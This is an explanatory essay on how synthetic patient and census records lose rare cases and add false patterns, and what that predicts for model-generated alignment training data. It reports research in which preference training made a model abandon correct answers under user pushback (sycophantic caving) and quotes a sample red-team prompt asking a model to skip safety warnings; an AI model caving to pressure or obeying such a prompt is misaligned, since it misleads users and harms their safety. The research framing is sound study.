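# What the failures of privacy-driven synthetic data predict about alignment training on model-generated data

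## What are synthetic records and model-generated alignment data?

Synthetic records are artificial rows of data, such as invented patients or tax returns, that a computer samples from a model of real ones. Hospitals, statistical offices and companies release them when law or ethics prevents them from releasing the real rows. Model-generated alignment data consists of examples, written or labeled by a language model, that developers use to train a model to be helpful, tell the truth, refuse dangerous requests and otherwise behave as they intend. In both cases, a model's output replaces data that would otherwise come from people, and someone then trains a new model on it. Statisticians have studied how this substitution fails since the 1990s. Alignment researchers have relied on it heavily only since about 2022, so the statisticians' findings may help them predict problems.

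### From real records to synthetic ones

In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that statistical agencies publish simulated data in place of confidential survey answers. *Synthetic Data*, Reiter's review of the thirty years that followed, describes the procedure. The agency draws a fresh random sample of people from its population list, fills in their unknown answers using models fitted to the real survey, and releases several versions of the result. In the same journal issue as Rubin's proposal, Roderick Little suggested a milder variant that keeps the real respondents and replaces only some of their values.

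Statistical agencies now release synthetic data, though most statisticians thought they never would. The US Census Bureau's Longitudinal Business Database, for instance, holds payroll and employment figures since 1975 for every US business with paid employees. Tax law protects even the fact that a business filed a return, so the Bureau could not publish any true values, and the usual remedies (capping large values, swapping values between records, adding noise) would have either exposed too much or ruined the data. The Bureau and the tax authority would release only a synthetic version.

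The pipeline has four steps: fit a generator to the real records, sample new rows from it, release those rows, and let others analyze them or train models on them. For the business database the generator was a chain of regressions, one set per industry, built on the identity

f(x₁, x₂, …, xₚ) = f(x₁) · f(x₂ | x₁) · … · f(xₚ | x₁, …, xₚ₋₁)

In words: draw the first variable, draw the second given the first, and carry on until the row is full. This is sequential regression. Other generators fill the same slot in the pipeline:

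- A Bayesian network stores a map of which columns depend on which, with a small frequency table for each linked group. Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data*, describe one such system, PrivBayes, that has served to publish national statistics on live births.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) pits two neural networks against each other. One produces rows and the other tries to tell them from real ones.
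- A language model can produce records as text, after further training on the real data or simply from a written description of what the user wants.

Whatever the generator, a relationship missing from it is also missing from its synthetic data, as Reiter points out. Suppose a drug harms only patients over eighty, but the generator treats side effects as independent of age. Generating more synthetic patients will not reveal that the harm depends on age.

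### Differential privacy

Synthetic rows can still reveal information about real people. In Reiter's example, a confidential file has four yes-or-no variables, and exactly one person answered no to all four. If the agency samples synthetic rows in proportion to the real frequencies and produces an all-no row, anyone who knows the method can tell that such a person exists.

Differential privacy is the standard mathematical answer. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A randomized procedure M, here the fitting of the generator and the sampling from it, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if for every set S of possible outputs

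Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) caps how much one record can change the probability of any output. At an epsilon of 0.1 the cap is a factor of about 1.1, so someone who studies the published file learns almost nothing about whether a given person was in the original data. At 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at 10 it is about 22,000. The cap holds even against an attacker who already knows every other record, and real attackers rarely do, so protection in practice can be stronger than the factor suggests. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions to the cap. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide from a mostly Google team, treats an epsilon below ten as reasonable and below one as strong. It also warns that "one record" can mean one row or everything that one person contributed, and that guarantees using different definitions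 are not comparable.

The agency provides this protection by adding random noise to the frequency tables of a Bayesian network or the training updates of a neural network. In Reiter's example, noise large enough to hide whether the all-no cell holds one person or nobody can also erase the cell. *Synthetic Data* (Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022), an explainer from the Alan Turing Institute, illustrates the same difficulty with a wealth dataset that includes a multi-billionaire. A generator trained on it either misrepresents the very rich or reveals information about them. Privacy noise is therefore one cause of rare-case loss, in which unusual cases become less frequent or disappear.

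Many synthetic records carry no such guarantee, however. According to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), about half of the leading vendors reportedly offer generators with differential privacy. In *Position*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) found that only one of seven commercial tools had an explicit epsilon and a quantifiable guarantee; in others the protection was optional, partial or only mentioned in the documentation. This matters for the comparison with alignment data because privacy noise cannot have caused a failure in synthetic records that were generated without it.

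### Train on synthetic, test on real

Synthetic records can be judged by how closely they match the real records, column by column and correlation by correlation, or by how well they work for a particular task. Jordon and colleagues call the first fidelity and the second utility. A dataset can score well on one and badly on the other.

The standard test of utility is train on synthetic, test on real (TSTR). Say a hospital wants to share data for predicting which patients will need readmission. An analyst trains a predictor on synthetic patient records, then scores it on real patients it has not seen. A second predictor, trained on real records and scored on the same patients, gives the benchmark, and the gap between the two scores shows how much performance is lost by training on synthetic data. Testing on real patients matters because any mistake by the generator would otherwise be in both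 the training data and the test data, and the score could come out too high.

### The alignment pipeline

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. That goal has little to do with honesty or safety, so developers add alignment training, which shows the model examples of better and worse behavior. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys how developers build the data for this training and divides each example into a prompt, a set of candidate responses, and a signal that ranks or scores those responses.

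Suppose a prompt is "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for my back?" Response A is "Yes, ibuprofen is safe for most adults." Response B is "Together they raise the risk of serious bleeding, so ask a pharmacist about something else first." The two responses and a label marking B as better make a preference pair. The label may come from a person or from a judge model, which is a language model used to label responses. A critique of A might be "This ignores the blood thinner that the user mentioned and gives advice for someone else." A red-team prompt, written to provoke bad behavior, might be "My doctor is overcautious. Skip the warnings and tell me how many ibuprofen I can take with warfarin."

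Developers commonly turn such pairs into behavior by training a reward model, which learns to score B above A. The language model then produces fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without the separate reward model. For each pair it computes

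Δ = log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. Training pushes Δ up. So the model learns from the *difference* between two responses, including any difference that nobody intended to teach.

### Where AI feedback came from

Until 2022, people typically supplied the labels, tens of thousands for one model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaced human labels of harmfulness with a model's judgments, guided by roughly ten written principles called a constitution.

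Bai and colleagues started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which would comply with nearly any request. They gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written in earlier exercises to bait a model into harmful replies. When asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, the assistant recommended an app. The researchers then instructed it to identify what was harmful in its reply, and its critique was that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. Next, they had it rewrite the reply in light of the critique. They repeated this cycle, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a fresh model on the final revisions.

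In the next stage, the revised model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a model chose the better one according to a principle, as if answering a multiple-choice question. Bai and colleagues combined the resulting preference pairs with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combined data, and used it for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels of harm. They were told to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which gave the method some advantage because reducing evasiveness was one of its aims. Still, the experiment resembles TSTR because people made the final judgments.

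### How much of the data models now write

*SpecAlign* (2026) describes how models next began labeling preferences at scale, followed by large ready-made collections of synthetic preferences. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful current example because its developers published their recipe in unusual detail. For the reasoning version, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 200,000 prompts for the preference stage. About 41,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and nearly 22,000 come from sets that a model wrote while playing assigned personas. A strong model, Qwen3 32B, writes every chosen response, and a far weaker model from the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, writes every rejected one. No judge compares the responses, as the developers assume that the stronger model's answer is generally better.

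The non-reasoning version combines 125,000 of these strong-against-weak pairs, another 125,000 pairs for which GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from the output of 23 models, and 10,000 longer conversations (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*).

Model-generated data is attractive because it is much cheaper than human data. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) built a simple pipeline in which one small model writes a user's question from a persona and two responses to it, and a judge model votes 32 times on which response is better. Each pair cost them between one and two cents, while they priced a human-labeled pair at $1.30. At every budget up to $1,000, models trained on the synthetic pairs matched or beat models trained on human ones. For general helpfulness,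 human data caught up only at $13,000, and only for two of three models. For summarization, it never caught up.

Developers generate alignment data because it is cheap and fast, which has little to do with privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues distinguish synthetic data grounded in real data from data that a generic model produces on request, and they note that the quality of the second kind can be hard even to evaluate. A hospital can check synthetic records against those of its real patients, but a developer who asks a model for 100,000 user questions may have no matching set of real ones.

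Even the encouraging result from Banerjee and colleagues is only partly a test on real data. The test prompts and reference answers came from existing datasets with human labels, but another language model judged which response was better. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, that model agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. That agreement is respectable, but the sample is tiny and the annotators were two of the paper's authors. The gains also flattened within a few hundred dollars of spending, which Banerjee and colleagues attribute to the limited quality of data from one generator and one judge.

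### Prompts, responses and judgments

"Model-generated" can therefore mean different things. At the fully synthetic extreme, a single model writes the prompts, answers them and ranks its own answers, as in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025).

| Pipeline | Prompts | Responses | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, harmlessness data | Include crowdworkers' red-team prompts | The model in training | A model applying written principles |
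| *Olmo 3*, reasoning version | Real users, existing datasets, models | One strong and one weak model | None per pair: the strong model always wins |
| Banerjee and colleagues | A model given a persona | The same model | A separate judge model, 32 votes |
| *Fully Self-Synthetic Data* | The model in training | The same model | The same model |

Each column can fail while the others are sound. If no prompt mentions blood thinners, even a perfect judge will never evaluate a response to a question about them. If the judge favors long answers, which Song lists among the known biases of judge models, realistic prompts and good responses will not keep the trained model from rambling.

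Responses can also cause problems on their own, as Blank and colleagues show most clearly. They measured how often a model abandons a correct factual answer when the user pushes back. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate was 12% before preference training and 32% after. Only 11 examples in the training data had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model caving. So they trained 15 new versions on the same prompts but changed which models wrote the responses. The more the model that wrote the chosen responses tended to cave, relative to the one that wrote the rejected responses, the more the trained model caved. When they swapped which of the two original models wrote the chosen responses and which wrote the rejected ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

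Using one model for several columns also risks correlated failures. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion tries. If they always coincide, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai discuss whole alignment techniques, but the same arithmetic applies within a pipeline, where a judge with the same blind spots as the writer will pass the writer's mistakes.

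### When a failure transfers

A failure of synthetic records transfers to alignment data if its cause is present in the alignment pipeline, researchers have observed the failure there, and it changes how the trained model behaves. This test is stricter than looking for resemblance, which is a poor guide because both kinds of data come from models and almost any flaw in one can look like a flaw in the other.

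Whether a failure of synthetic records is likely to recur in alignment data depends on its cause. Ordinary preference data contains no privacy noise, so the damage noise does to synthetic records gives no reason to expect the same damage in alignment. But Zhao and colleagues describe a failure that doesn't require noise: generators learn common patterns well and sparse regions poorly because their training rewards this. Language models could fail for the same reason, but this remains a prediction until someone looks for the resulting gaps in alignment data. Even if someone finds a gap, it may make no difference, because the trained model may still handle the missing cases properly.

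The caving result passes all three parts. In synthetic records, an artifact is a pattern that comes from the generator rather than the world. In half of the Olmo 3 data, one model wrote every chosen response, so its patterns coincided exactly with the label "better". Blank and colleagues traced the effect mainly to that half, and the trained model's behavior changed. The evidence covers only small models and one kind of misbehavior. The effect also depends on how developers build the pairs. For Tülu 3, an earlier open model, developers had a judge choose among responses from many models, and the model caved slightly less after preference training than before. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt its data with the strong-against-weak recipe, the caving rate more than doubled.

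## How much is lost when synthetic records replace real ones, and which cases lose most?

A model trained on synthetic records usually does slightly worse on real patients than one trained on real records, by zero to seven percentage points in most of the tests below. Synthetic records preserve common diagnoses almost completely, but thousands of rare ones can disappear from a hospital's synthetic data without much effect on its overall score.

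### The average loss

Rankin, Black and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests in *Reliability of Supervised Machine Learning Using Synthetic Data in Health Care* (2020). They took 19 public health datasets, ranging from 87 surgical patients to 29,072 people in a stroke dataset. They made synthetic versions of each with three generators: sequential regression, a variant of it that uses decision trees, and a Bayesian network. They then trained five kinds of classifier on each version and scored them on real records.

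In 263 of 285 comparisons (92%), the classifier trained on synthetic records was less accurate than the same classifier trained on real ones. Accuracy differed by an average of 6 to 7 points for three of the five types of classifier (a linear classifier, nearest neighbors and a support vector machine), and by 18 to 19 points for decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees.

The larger figure may be inflated, so the 6 or 7 points are a safer guide. When trained on real records, the decision tree scored 100% on 7 of the 19 datasets, including one with only 106 tissue samples in six classes. Perfect accuracy on unseen samples from such a small dataset is hard to believe, and the most likely explanation is that some test rows were also in the training data. This is a guess, because Rankin and colleagues describe an ordinary split, with 75% of rows for training and 25% for testing.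 But decision trees memorize training rows easily, so a leak would raise their accuracy after training on real records more than it would for the other classifiers.

Tree-based models also affect the study's results on choosing a model. A health department might release synthetic records so that outside researchers can find the best type of model for its real data. The type that did best after training on synthetic records was also the best on real records in only 4 or 5 of the 19 datasets, depending on the generator. Without the two tree-based types, the number rises to between 10 and 14.

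Losses can be smaller when there is more data. *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort* (Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues, 2026) used the records of about 909,000 adults with diabetes in Andalusia, Spain. Its generator was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each patient's history and reconstruct it. Each run produced 800,000 synthetic patients, and the researchers discarded about 12% of them for faults such as having no diabetes diagnosis. They then trained models to predict which patients would develop chronic kidney disease.

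The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops the disease than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On real patients, the model trained on real data scored 0.73 and the model trained on synthetic data scored 0.70. The parts of a patient's history that mattered most were also largely the same for both models.

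In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) separated the loss due to the generator from the loss due to privacy protection, which neither earlier study did. They trained classifiers on Texas hospital records from 2013 to sort patients into five levels of mortality risk, and tested them on patients from 2014. One generator was a plain Bayesian network. The other was PrivBayes, the same kind of network with privacy noise added. They set epsilon to 10, which is a weak privacy guarantee.

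| Training data | Accuracy with 1,000 real records | Accuracy with 5,000 real records |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic, no privacy noise | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Synthetic, epsilon of 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

With 1,000 records, the generator lowers accuracy by 4.2 points and the noise lowers it by another 6. With 5,000 records, the noise lowers it by only half a point, since the same amount of noise matters less when there are more patients to count. The loss from the generator itself is slightly larger, at 5.3 points, perhaps because a network with a limited number of links between columns can't make full use of the extra data. An older method did better than either generator on the smaller dataset. When Stadler and colleagues merged detailed categories, capped extreme values and removed patients with rare traits, accuracy was 70.5%.

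Some generators lose nothing measurable. In *Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness* (Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023), the best generator matched real data at epsilons above 5, with an AUROC of 0.684 for both. PrivBayes came close, at 0.668. But the data were much simpler than a hospital's. One dataset, on prisoners who reoffend, had only three predictors apart from race (the severity of the charge, the number of earlier crimes and an age group), so it contained few rare combinations to lose.

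### Why a small average loss can mislead

Accuracy counts every patient equally, so a rare group barely affects it. On the stroke dataset in Rankin and colleagues' study, three of the five classifiers scored 98.1% whether they were trained on the real records or on any of the three synthetic versions. These equal scores may not mean that nothing was lost, because if about 2% of the people in the dataset had a stroke, a classifier could get the same score by predicting that nobody did.

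*An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers trained on real and synthetic records. The real data covered 5,831 people in rural Korea, of whom 48 had had a stroke. Classifiers trained on the real records found none of the stroke cases, a recall of zero. Those trained on synthetic records from CTGAN, a GAN for tables, found some of the cases, though their overall accuracy was lower.

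So synthetic records don't always make rare cases harder to find. CTGAN's training samples rare categories more often than they occur in the data, which may be why it helped here. The evidence is weak, because each test set contained only about five stroke patients, so finding one more raises recall by 20 points. The result does show a weakness in train on synthetic, test on real (TSTR). If a model trained on real records already fails to detect a rare disease, a gap of zero means that the model trained on synthetic records fails too.

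### A hospital with half its diagnoses missing

We can see which cases disappear by counting them. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared five generators of health records in *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation*, using MIMIC-III, a large database of intensive-care patients. Their training set had 45,517 patients and 6,955 different diagnosis codes. A few codes are very common, but most are rare.

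Earlier studies had usually avoided the rare codes by keeping only the first three digits, which leaves 1,071 broad categories that merge very different conditions. Code 427, for example, covers both a harmless fast heartbeat and ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the generators to handle the full list of codes.

Two of the five generators, MedGAN and CorGAN, are GANs that flatten a patient's whole history into one row. The other three produce a sequence of visits. HALO and PromptEHR are designed for health records. The third is a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained from scratch on diagnosis codes instead of words. Each generator produced about 10,000 synthetic patients.

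| Generator | Different codes produced | Share of the real codes | Prevalence R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 3,849 | 55% | 0.95 |
| MedGAN | 2,429 | 35% | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 | 2,244 | 32% | 0.87 |
| PromptEHR | 1,772 | 25% | 0.87 |
| CorGAN | 1,467 | 21% | 0.62 |

The last column gives the usual summary score, which compares how common each diagnosis code is among real and synthetic patients. A perfect match scores 1. HALO has the best coverage and scores 0.95, yet 45% of the diagnosis codes in the real records never occur in its data. MedGAN has the highest score but leaves out almost two-thirds of the codes.

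The score can be so high because common codes dominate it. If a diagnosis affects a third of all patients, getting its frequency slightly wrong produces a larger error than omitting a diagnosis that affects one patient in 45,000. When Jiang and colleagues divided the codes into ten equal groups by frequency, every generator did well on the most common tenth. The match fell steeply from the fifth group onward, and for GPT-2 and CorGAN it was close to zero by the seventh.

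Sample size explains part of the missing coverage. The synthetic hospitals have about 10,000 patients each, while the real one has 45,517. Making 10,000 random draws from the real data would include a code that only one patient has about 20% of the time, a code that five patients have 67% of the time, and a code that twenty have 99% of the time. Even a perfect generator would miss many of the rarest codes, so the true shortfall is smaller than the 45% to 79% that the table implies. The right control would have been a random sample of 10,000 real patients, which Jiang and colleagues don't include.

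But sample size can't explain why the generators differ so much from one another. HALO produced 3,849 different codes across 10,000 patients, while CorGAN produced 2,382 fewer across the same number. A new generator trained on CorGAN's records would have no way to recover the missing codes.

A generator can also keep rare diagnoses but distort them. In the diabetes study, Ortuño and colleagues found that errors in how often a condition occurred were substantially larger for conditions affecting fewer than 5% of patients. Some very rare conditions that tended to occur together in real patients tended to exclude each other in synthetic ones. The generator also produced too many women overall, but too few among patients with some rare conditions, including autism. Even so, the model trained on these records predicted kidney disease nearly as well as the model trained on real data.

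### What happens to unusual patients and small groups

Counting codes shows which cases are missing from the data, but not whether a model trained on the data gets worse at handling similar cases, which is what matters to a patient. Stadler and colleagues tested this with individual outliers in the Texas records, such as patients with rare traits or extremely high charges. They chose five outliers from 2013 and five similar patients from 2014 as test cases. They repeatedly trained classifiers on the original data with and without a given outlier, and measured how much including the outlier changed the chance of a correct prediction for each test patient.

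In one case, including an outlier raised the chance of a correct prediction for a similar patient by 19 percentage points. Traditional anonymization preserved this benefit, but with synthetic records from PrivBayes at an epsilon of 1, it fell to 2 percentage points.

Differential privacy is meant to reduce the influence of any single record. But an epsilon of 1 doesn't by itself rule out a benefit of 0.19, such as a rise from 40% to 59% in the chance of a correct prediction. The plain Bayesian network, which has no privacy guarantee, also weakened the influence of outliers. When the classifier trained on 1,000 real records, another of the five outliers changed the chance of a correct prediction by at least 0.3 for four of the test patients. When it trained on synthetic records from the plain network, no effect was larger than 0.15, and with records from PrivBayes none was larger than 0.06.

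That second outlier had made predictions worse, so reducing its influence helped. Generators weaken the signal from unusual patients whether it is useful or misleading. The experiment is also small, with 25 pairs of patients chosen by hand, and it measures the effect of a single record. If a hospital had fifty similar patients, the synthetic records might preserve much more of their shared pattern.

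For whole groups, the effect on size depends on the method. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, trained three private generators on census, hospital and shopping records and on images of handwritten digits. PrivBayes made groups more equal in size, so minorities grew, while PATE-GAN made small groups smaller. (PATE-GAN trains several "teacher" networks to recognize real records, each using a separate slice of the data, and their noisy votes train the network that the generator has to fool.) The third generator, DP-WGAN, roughly preserved group proportions in the simplest tests but distorted them when there were more groups. For PrivBayes and PATE-GAN, stronger privacy generally increased the distortion.

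In one test, Ganev and colleagues cut the number of handwritten eights to a tenth of the number for the most common digit. PATE-GAN then produced no eights, even with the privacy protection turned off. In the hospital data, when one sex made up less than a quarter of the patients, at nearly every privacy level PATE-GAN generated hardly any patients of that sex.

Classifiers trained on PrivBayes data didn't do well on minorities, even though the data contained more of them. Accuracy usually fell further, or became more erratic, for smaller groups, whether the generator had made those groups larger or smaller than in the real data. Majorities lost accuracy too, and Ganev and colleagues sum up the pattern as "everybody gets poorer." The number of synthetic records for a group is therefore a poor guide to how much real information they contain about it.

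### Cause 1: too few examples

Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000 and a hospital has the records of 1,000 patients. There is a 37% chance that none of them has the disease, and then no generator can learn about it from the data. If two patients have the disease and both happen to smoke, the generator cannot determine from the data whether smoking matters.

Generating more rows doesn't add information. Kim and colleagues added synthetic patients with the rare disease to the real training data, aiming to raise the disease's prevalence by 10%, 20% and 30%, but detection didn't consistently improve. Ortuño and colleagues also found no benefit from adding synthetic patients to their full dataset, although they think it might help where real records are scarce.

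This cause affects any model that learns from a finite set of examples, with or without privacy protection. That includes models trained directly on the real records, as happened with the stroke patients in Korea.

### Cause 2: training rewards common cases

Scarcity alone can't explain the loss. After Ganev and colleagues reduced the number of eights, about 600 images of them remained, which is plenty to learn what an eight looks like. Eights were rare only compared with the other digits.

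Relative rarity matters because generators typically learn by reducing their average error over all records. Suppose 40% of patients have high blood pressure, and a generator gives it to only 20%. Under log loss, the standard measure of error for predicted probabilities, the mistake adds this much to the average loss per patient:

0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.2) + 0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.8) ≈ 0.105

Now suppose one patient in 10,000 has a rare disease, and the generator gives it to one in 20,000, again half the true rate. The same formula gives about 0.00002, over 5,000 times smaller. Training therefore pushes the generator strongly to correct the first error and hardly at all to correct the second. Developers can counteract this by giving rare cases more weight. HALO, which trains on a loss of this kind, has an optional setting that gives more weight to the codes a patient has, but Jiang and colleagues left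 it off.

GANs have a different objective but a similar result. The generator is trained only to produce records that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. If the generator never produces a disease that affects one patient in 10,000, the discriminator has to process about 10,000 real records to find one whose diagnosis distinguishes it from the synthetic ones.

The same pressure may remove unusually complicated patients. In the real intensive-care data, visits average 11 diagnosis codes and some have more than 30. The three generators that produce sequences averaged between 8 and 9 codes per visit, and most of their visits had fewer than 15. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which is summed over all codes and so penalizes long visits more. The diabetes generator also showed a bias toward simple patients. Around a fifth of its synthetic patients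 matched a real one, and nearly all of those matches had few diagnoses or none beyond diabetes. Ortuño and colleagues attribute both this and the errors for rare conditions to the generator's tendency to reproduce regular, frequent patterns.

This mechanism doesn't depend on privacy protection. In the intensive-care benchmark, none of the five generators added privacy noise, and all of them did badly on rare codes. The diabetes study can't prove the point, because its training used a differentially private method that may have contributed to the errors.

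### Cause 3: sampling cuts off unlikely outputs

A generator can learn that a rare diagnosis exists and still never produce it. After training, it assigns a probability to each possible output, and a separate rule turns those probabilities into records. Many of these rules discard unlikely outputs because such outputs are often mistakes.

The GPT-2 generator used two such rules, both standard for language models. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely options at each step. Here k was 50, so at any point in a patient's history the generator could choose from at most 50 of the 6,955 codes. Nucleus sampling keeps options in order from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%, and drops the rest. If a thousand rare diagnoses together make up the last 5%, none of them can appear at that step. They can still appear at other steps, for example after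 an earlier diagnosis that makes one of them more likely.

PromptEHR also used nucleus sampling, along with an adjustment meant to match the real frequencies. At each step, Jiang and colleagues took the score that the model gave to a code and added twice the logarithm of the code's frequency in the training data:

adjusted score = model's score + 2 · log(frequency)

Since scores are logarithms of relative probabilities, adding 2 · log(frequency) multiplies a code's relative probability by the square of its frequency. If the model gives two codes equal scores but one is 100 times as common in the training data, the adjustment makes the common one 10,000 times as likely to be chosen. The model has presumably already learned that the other code is rarer, so the adjustment penalizes it again. This may be why PromptEHR produced fewer codes than the much simpler GPT-2 generator.

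The two GANs also apply a cutoff. They output a number for each diagnosis and set any value below one half to zero. A patient with a 10% chance of a rare complication therefore never gets it, when one in ten such patients should. HALO has no cutoff, so a code it gives a 10% probability appears 10% of the time.

HALO also had the best coverage, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because HALO differs from the others in size and design too. A direct test would run the same trained generator with and without the cutoff and count the codes. Cutoffs don't depend on any privacy guarantee and are easy to change, unlike the first two causes, although removing them lets through more errors.

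### Cause 4: privacy noise

Privacy noise damages rare cases most because those are the people it has to hide. When Jiang and colleagues included rarer codes, attackers generally got better at guessing which patients were in the training data. Stadler and colleagues found an outlier in the Texas data whose presence an attacker could infer almost perfectly from CTGAN's synthetic records. So a generator without privacy noise can lose most rare cases and still expose a few of them.

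Suppose a hospital publishes a table of patient counts, with one cell for each combination of traits. Adding or removing one patient changes one cell by 1. To satisfy differential privacy, the hospital can add a random number to every cell, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its standard deviation, the typical size of the noise, is

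√2 / ε

which is about 14 when epsilon is 0.1. For a cell with 5,000 patients, this is an error of about 0.3%. For a cell with 5 patients, the noise is almost three times the size of the count, and there is a 30% chance that the published number will be zero or less.

A negative number of patients makes no sense, so PrivBayes replaces negative counts with zero. This seems harmless, but it introduces a bias. In an empty cell, the noise is positive half the time and negative half the time, and would average out to zero. Once the hospital has removed the negative half, the average is

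∫₀^∞ x · (ε/2) · e^(−εx) dx = 1 / (2ε)

At an epsilon of 0.1, an empty cell ends up with an average of 5 imaginary patients, and a cell with 5 real patients ends up with an average of 8. The generator can't distinguish a rare condition that exists from a combination that no patient has.

The bias adds up because tables with many columns consist mostly of empty cells. Suppose a hospital has 4,750 men and 250 women, and its table has 500 cells for each sex, nearly all of them empty. Noise and clipping add about 2,500 imaginary patients of each sex, so women go from 5% of the table to more than a quarter. Ganev and colleagues suggest that clipping is why PrivBayes makes groups more equal in size. The extra records don't help a classifier, because most of the added women have combinations of traits that came from the noise.

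In practice the noise per cell can be larger than this, because PrivBayes splits its epsilon between choosing the links in the network and filling in several tables. The noise shrinks quickly as the privacy guarantee loosens. At an epsilon of 1, its standard deviation is 1.4 and an empty cell gains half a patient on average.

Neural networks usually get their privacy protection differently. In DP-WGAN, the training procedure caps how much any single record can change the model, then adds noise to the combined change. The cap has little effect on what the model learns about typical patients, because thousands of similar records push the model in the same direction, but an unusual patient has few similar records to reinforce the signal. PATE-GAN's noisy votes may put small groups at a similar disadvantage, since a teacher trained on few members of a group is likely to reject them as fake. The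 missing eights suggest that this can happen even without noise, because each teacher is trained on only a slice of the data.

Of the four causes, only privacy noise arises from a privacy guarantee, so the other three could also affect ordinary alignment data. Language models also learn from few examples of rare situations and train on an average loss dominated by common text, and developers often sample from them with the same top-k and nucleus cutoffs that Jiang and colleagues used. This predicts that model-written preferences, critiques and red-team prompts will underrepresent unusual cases, and that a good average score won't reveal the problem.

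## What false patterns do generators add, and why do tests on synthetic data miss them?

Besides losing rare cases, generators can get common ones wrong. In the studies below, they inflated an average hospital charge more than twentyfold, erased the effect of a treatment, and linked sex to income in data where the two were unrelated. A researcher who has only the synthetic records will usually miss these errors, because any records set aside for testing come from the same generator and contain the same errors. Standard error bars don't help, since they treat the synthetic records as real.

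### An average charge twenty times too high

In samples of the real Texas hospital records, the average accommodation charge per patient was between $9,000 and $11,000. In synthetic records that Stadler and colleagues generated with a plain Bayesian network, it was between $218,000 and $232,000.

The network had no privacy noise. The error came from the generator's settings for the lowest and highest values allowed in each numerical column. Stadler and colleagues took these limits from a different set of patients, and the resulting range was far too wide for the sample. When they used the sample's own lowest and highest values, the average error fell from $215,000 to $9,000, which is still about as large as the true average.

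The likely cause is binning. This kind of generator divides the range into equal bins, learns what share of patients falls into each, and picks values at random from within the bins. If the range runs from zero to $9 million and there are 20 bins, the lowest bin covers everything up to $450,000. Nearly all patients fall into it, and values picked evenly from it average $225,000, whatever the real charges were. I made up the range and the number of bins, but a wide range alone can produce an error of this size.

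Using the sample's own limits isn't a safe fix, because the highest charge belongs to a single patient and the range can reveal that this patient is in the data. With those limits, three of the five outliers in the study had little protection from an attacker, even when the generator added privacy noise. So protecting privacy causes this artifact even without noise, and noise made it worse. With PrivBayes at an epsilon of 10, the average error was $621,000, probably because clipping put imaginary patients into the empty upper bins.

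Classifiers trained on records from the plain network were only 4 to 5 points less accurate at predicting mortality risk. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the table is right.

### Relationships that disappear or appear

With real patients, nobody knows the exact effect of a treatment, so it is hard to tell how badly a generator distorts it. For this reason, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, simulated a patient population with five variables (age, disease stage, a biomarker, therapy and death) and chose how strongly each one affected the others. They drew 200 samples at each of five sizes, from 50 to 5,000 patients, trained generators on every sample, and measured the same effects in the synthetic records.

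The table gives the average error with 5,000 patients. An error of −100% means that the effect has vanished.

| Generator | Share on therapy | Share who died | Effect of age on death | Effect of therapy on death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthpop (sequential regression) | −0.1% | −2.4% | +2.4% | −2.7% |
| Bayesian network | −0.9% | +3.2% | −58% | −55% |
| CTGAN | −0.2% | +5.3% | −98% | −101% |

CTGAN gets the share of patients on therapy almost exactly right, but in its records, therapy makes no difference to who dies. A researcher using those records would conclude that the treatment doesn't work. The error was about the same with 50 patients, so more data didn't help.

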